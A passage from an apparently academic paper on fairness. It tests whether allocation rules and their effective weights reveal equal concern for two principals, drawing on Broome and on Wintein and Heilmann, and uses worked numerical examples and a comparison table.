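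Two examples from Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, show that weights provide little information about claims. In the first, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. A fair division gives Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, half of what each is owed. In the second, Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three days, and the project is worth 20. Fair shares are 5 for Anna and 15 for Beta.

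The same weights can reflect claims of equal or unequal strength. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the money they receive. In both examples, the fair division then maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which the person with the larger share counts about 1.73 (√3) times as much. But Romeo's duties to his two creditors are equally strong and he just owes Benvolio more money, whereas Beta's claim is three times as strong as Anna's.

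If A and B have paid for half of the hour each, they plausibly have equal claims to the time, and Broome's principle supports giving them 30 minutes each. That argument doesn't depend on the resulting weights of 1 to 3. If A and B are instead patients with equal claims to good health, the principle might support something closer to equal utilities. Piller points out that Broome's theory leaves open what people have claims to. For example, if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, young patients have a stronger claim than old ones, but if the claim is only to medical attention, age makes no difference.

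Broome does not weigh claims against each other to decide what is fair, but he does weigh fairness against other goods. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but he thinks one should save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Piller says that Broome "consequentialises" fairness in this sense.

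The sceptic could therefore ask how much total utility Broome would give up to avoid an unfair division, and derive effective weights from the answer. But these weights would measure how bad unfairness is. They would not mean that B matters more than A, because unfairness to A would count in the same way.

Giving nothing to everyone with equal claims also satisfies Broome's principle. In the first example, Romeo could pay 5 and 15 and keep the other 20 without treating either creditor unfairly relative to the other. Broome would say that Romeo should still pay more, but for reasons other than fairness. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness itself requires him to satisfy the claims as far as he can. On their account, a designer who withholds a benefit that people have claims to cannot defend the decision just by pointing out that everyone went without.

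### What the replies leave open

An equality rule reveals no more about a designer's reasons than effective weights do. The profit-seeking lender that Rolf and colleagues describe will approve equal shares of two groups if the law requires it, with no concern for anyone in either group. It gives all borrowers' welfare the same base weight, but only because that weight is zero. A defender of an equality rule therefore has to show that the system, or whoever designed it, gives the principals' interests some positive weight.

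A negative weight creates a different difficulty. In the shared service, the equal-utility rule leaves both principals with nothing, and A's effective weight is −1. The designer can fairly say that this number was not a reason for adopting the rule, but A can still ask what justifies the loss. The designer can point to B's gain when the rule divides the hour, but not in the shared service, where no one gains from A's loss.

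The designer could say that equality matters even when it benefits nobody, or that the rule was written for other cases. If the rule was written for other cases, the designer meant A no harm but has a reason to change it. A designer who understood the effect and kept the rule anyway would have to defend levelling down on grounds other than concern for A's or B's utility.

A defender has to rest the case for equal concern on the objective and the rule together, because the equal base weights are not enough. On their own, equal base weights can make a disadvantage worse, as in Sen's example, and whether they are equal at all depends on the unit of utility.

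### Three tests

We learn more from how a system would choose in other situations than from a single set of weights. Suppose four designers have systems that all currently give A 6 minutes and B 54. The first and second tests change A's and B's factors, which start at 3 and 1. The third adds a gift that the equality rule does not cover, worth 0.3 units of utility to A or 0.2 to B.

| System | Minutes (A, B) after exchanging the factors | Minutes (A, B) after raising A's factor to 6 | Who gets the gift |
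| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-utility rule, base weights of 1 and 1 | 54, 6 | 1.6, 58.4 | A |
| Equal-utility rule, base weights of 0.5 and 1.5 | 54, 6 | 1.6, 58.4 | B |
| No rule, weights of 1 for A and 9 for B | 0.1, 59.9 | 18.5, 41.5 | B |
| No rule, a weight of 9 for whoever gets less from the same time | 54, 6 | 18.5, 41.5 | B |

#### Exchanging situations

Suppose A now gets √x from x hours and B gets 3√y from y hours. Under the equal-utility rule, they swap both their minutes and their effective weights. The designer who fixed B's weight at 9 gives A only about five seconds. Swapping the utility functions in this way tests for favouritism towards a particular principal. Economists use the same idea when they require that a measure of social welfare not change if two people exchange levels of wellbeing.

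The test is easy to pass, though. A designer who gives the whole hour to whoever can use it best also passes, as does the profit-seeking lender, who would swap the groups' cut-offs if their prospects of repaying were swapped. The result can also depend on what counts as a person's situation. If B simply dislikes the service, one could treat the dislike as a circumstance to exchange or as part of who B is. Dworkin's distinction between tastes and disabilities is one way to decide.

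Failing the test is stronger evidence of partiality, but not proof. For example, a designer might have promised B most of the hour, which would give B a claim that A lacks. Passing is weak evidence about the designer's motives, because a designer who is sure that B will always get less from the service could adopt an equality rule just to favour B.

#### Changing productivity

When A's factor rises to 6, the equal-utility rule leaves both principals slightly better off. The designer who gives a weight of 9 to whoever gets less from the service passed the exchange test, but under that weighting the rise in A's factor leaves B worse off. Raising A's factor therefore distinguishes a rule of equality from a priority of fixed size.

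If A's factor falls to 0.5, the equal-utility rule gives A 48 minutes and B 12, and A's utility counts four times as much as B's. If the earlier weights had shown greater concern for B, these would show greater concern for A, although the only change is that A gets less from the service. More plausibly, the designer's concern stayed the same.

But a rule whose weights change may still lack equal concern, and fixed weights do not always show favouritism. A utilitarian, for example, gives both principals a weight of 1 throughout. Checking whether the weights change also does not distinguish the equal-utility rule from maximin. A rule may pass this test even though a system built from it fails, as a fitted kidney score with frozen weights would.

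#### A benefit outside the rule

One of the two systems with an equal-utility rule has base weights that favour B, but both make the same choices in the first two tests because the multiplier makes up for the difference in weights.

The gift reveals that difference if it doesn't change how useful the time is, because each system then compares the benefits at its base weights. With weights of 1 and 1, A gets the gift because A's benefit of 0.3 is larger than B's 0.2. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the weighted benefits are 0.15 and 0.30, so B gets it. Varying the size of the gift would show the exact ratio of the base weights, since the second designer is indifferent when A would gain three times as much as B.

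Lang's comparison of climate models works in a similar way, since a ban on transfers leaves open how much climate damage counts.

The test works only if the gift is outside the rule. Suppose the rule covered A's and B's utility from the gift as well as from the hour. If A got the gift, A would get 3 minutes of the hour and both utilities would be 0.97. If B got it, B would need less time, so A would get 8.5 minutes and both utilities would be 1.13. Both would therefore be better off if B got the gift, but an observer who saw B get it might conclude that the system cared less about A.

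This test also exposes the lender's indifference. Where the parity law does not apply, a lender who cares only about profit will not give up any money to help a borrower from either group. A lender who does help might still be doing it for the sake of reputation, so even this test cannot prove a good motive.

A designer who gives the gift to A shows that the base weights are equal in the chosen unit, or at least do not favour B by more than 3 to 2. This does not show that the rule takes enough into account. A's utility is now 1.25 while B's is still 0.95, and if A also gains more from every later gift, A will get them all.
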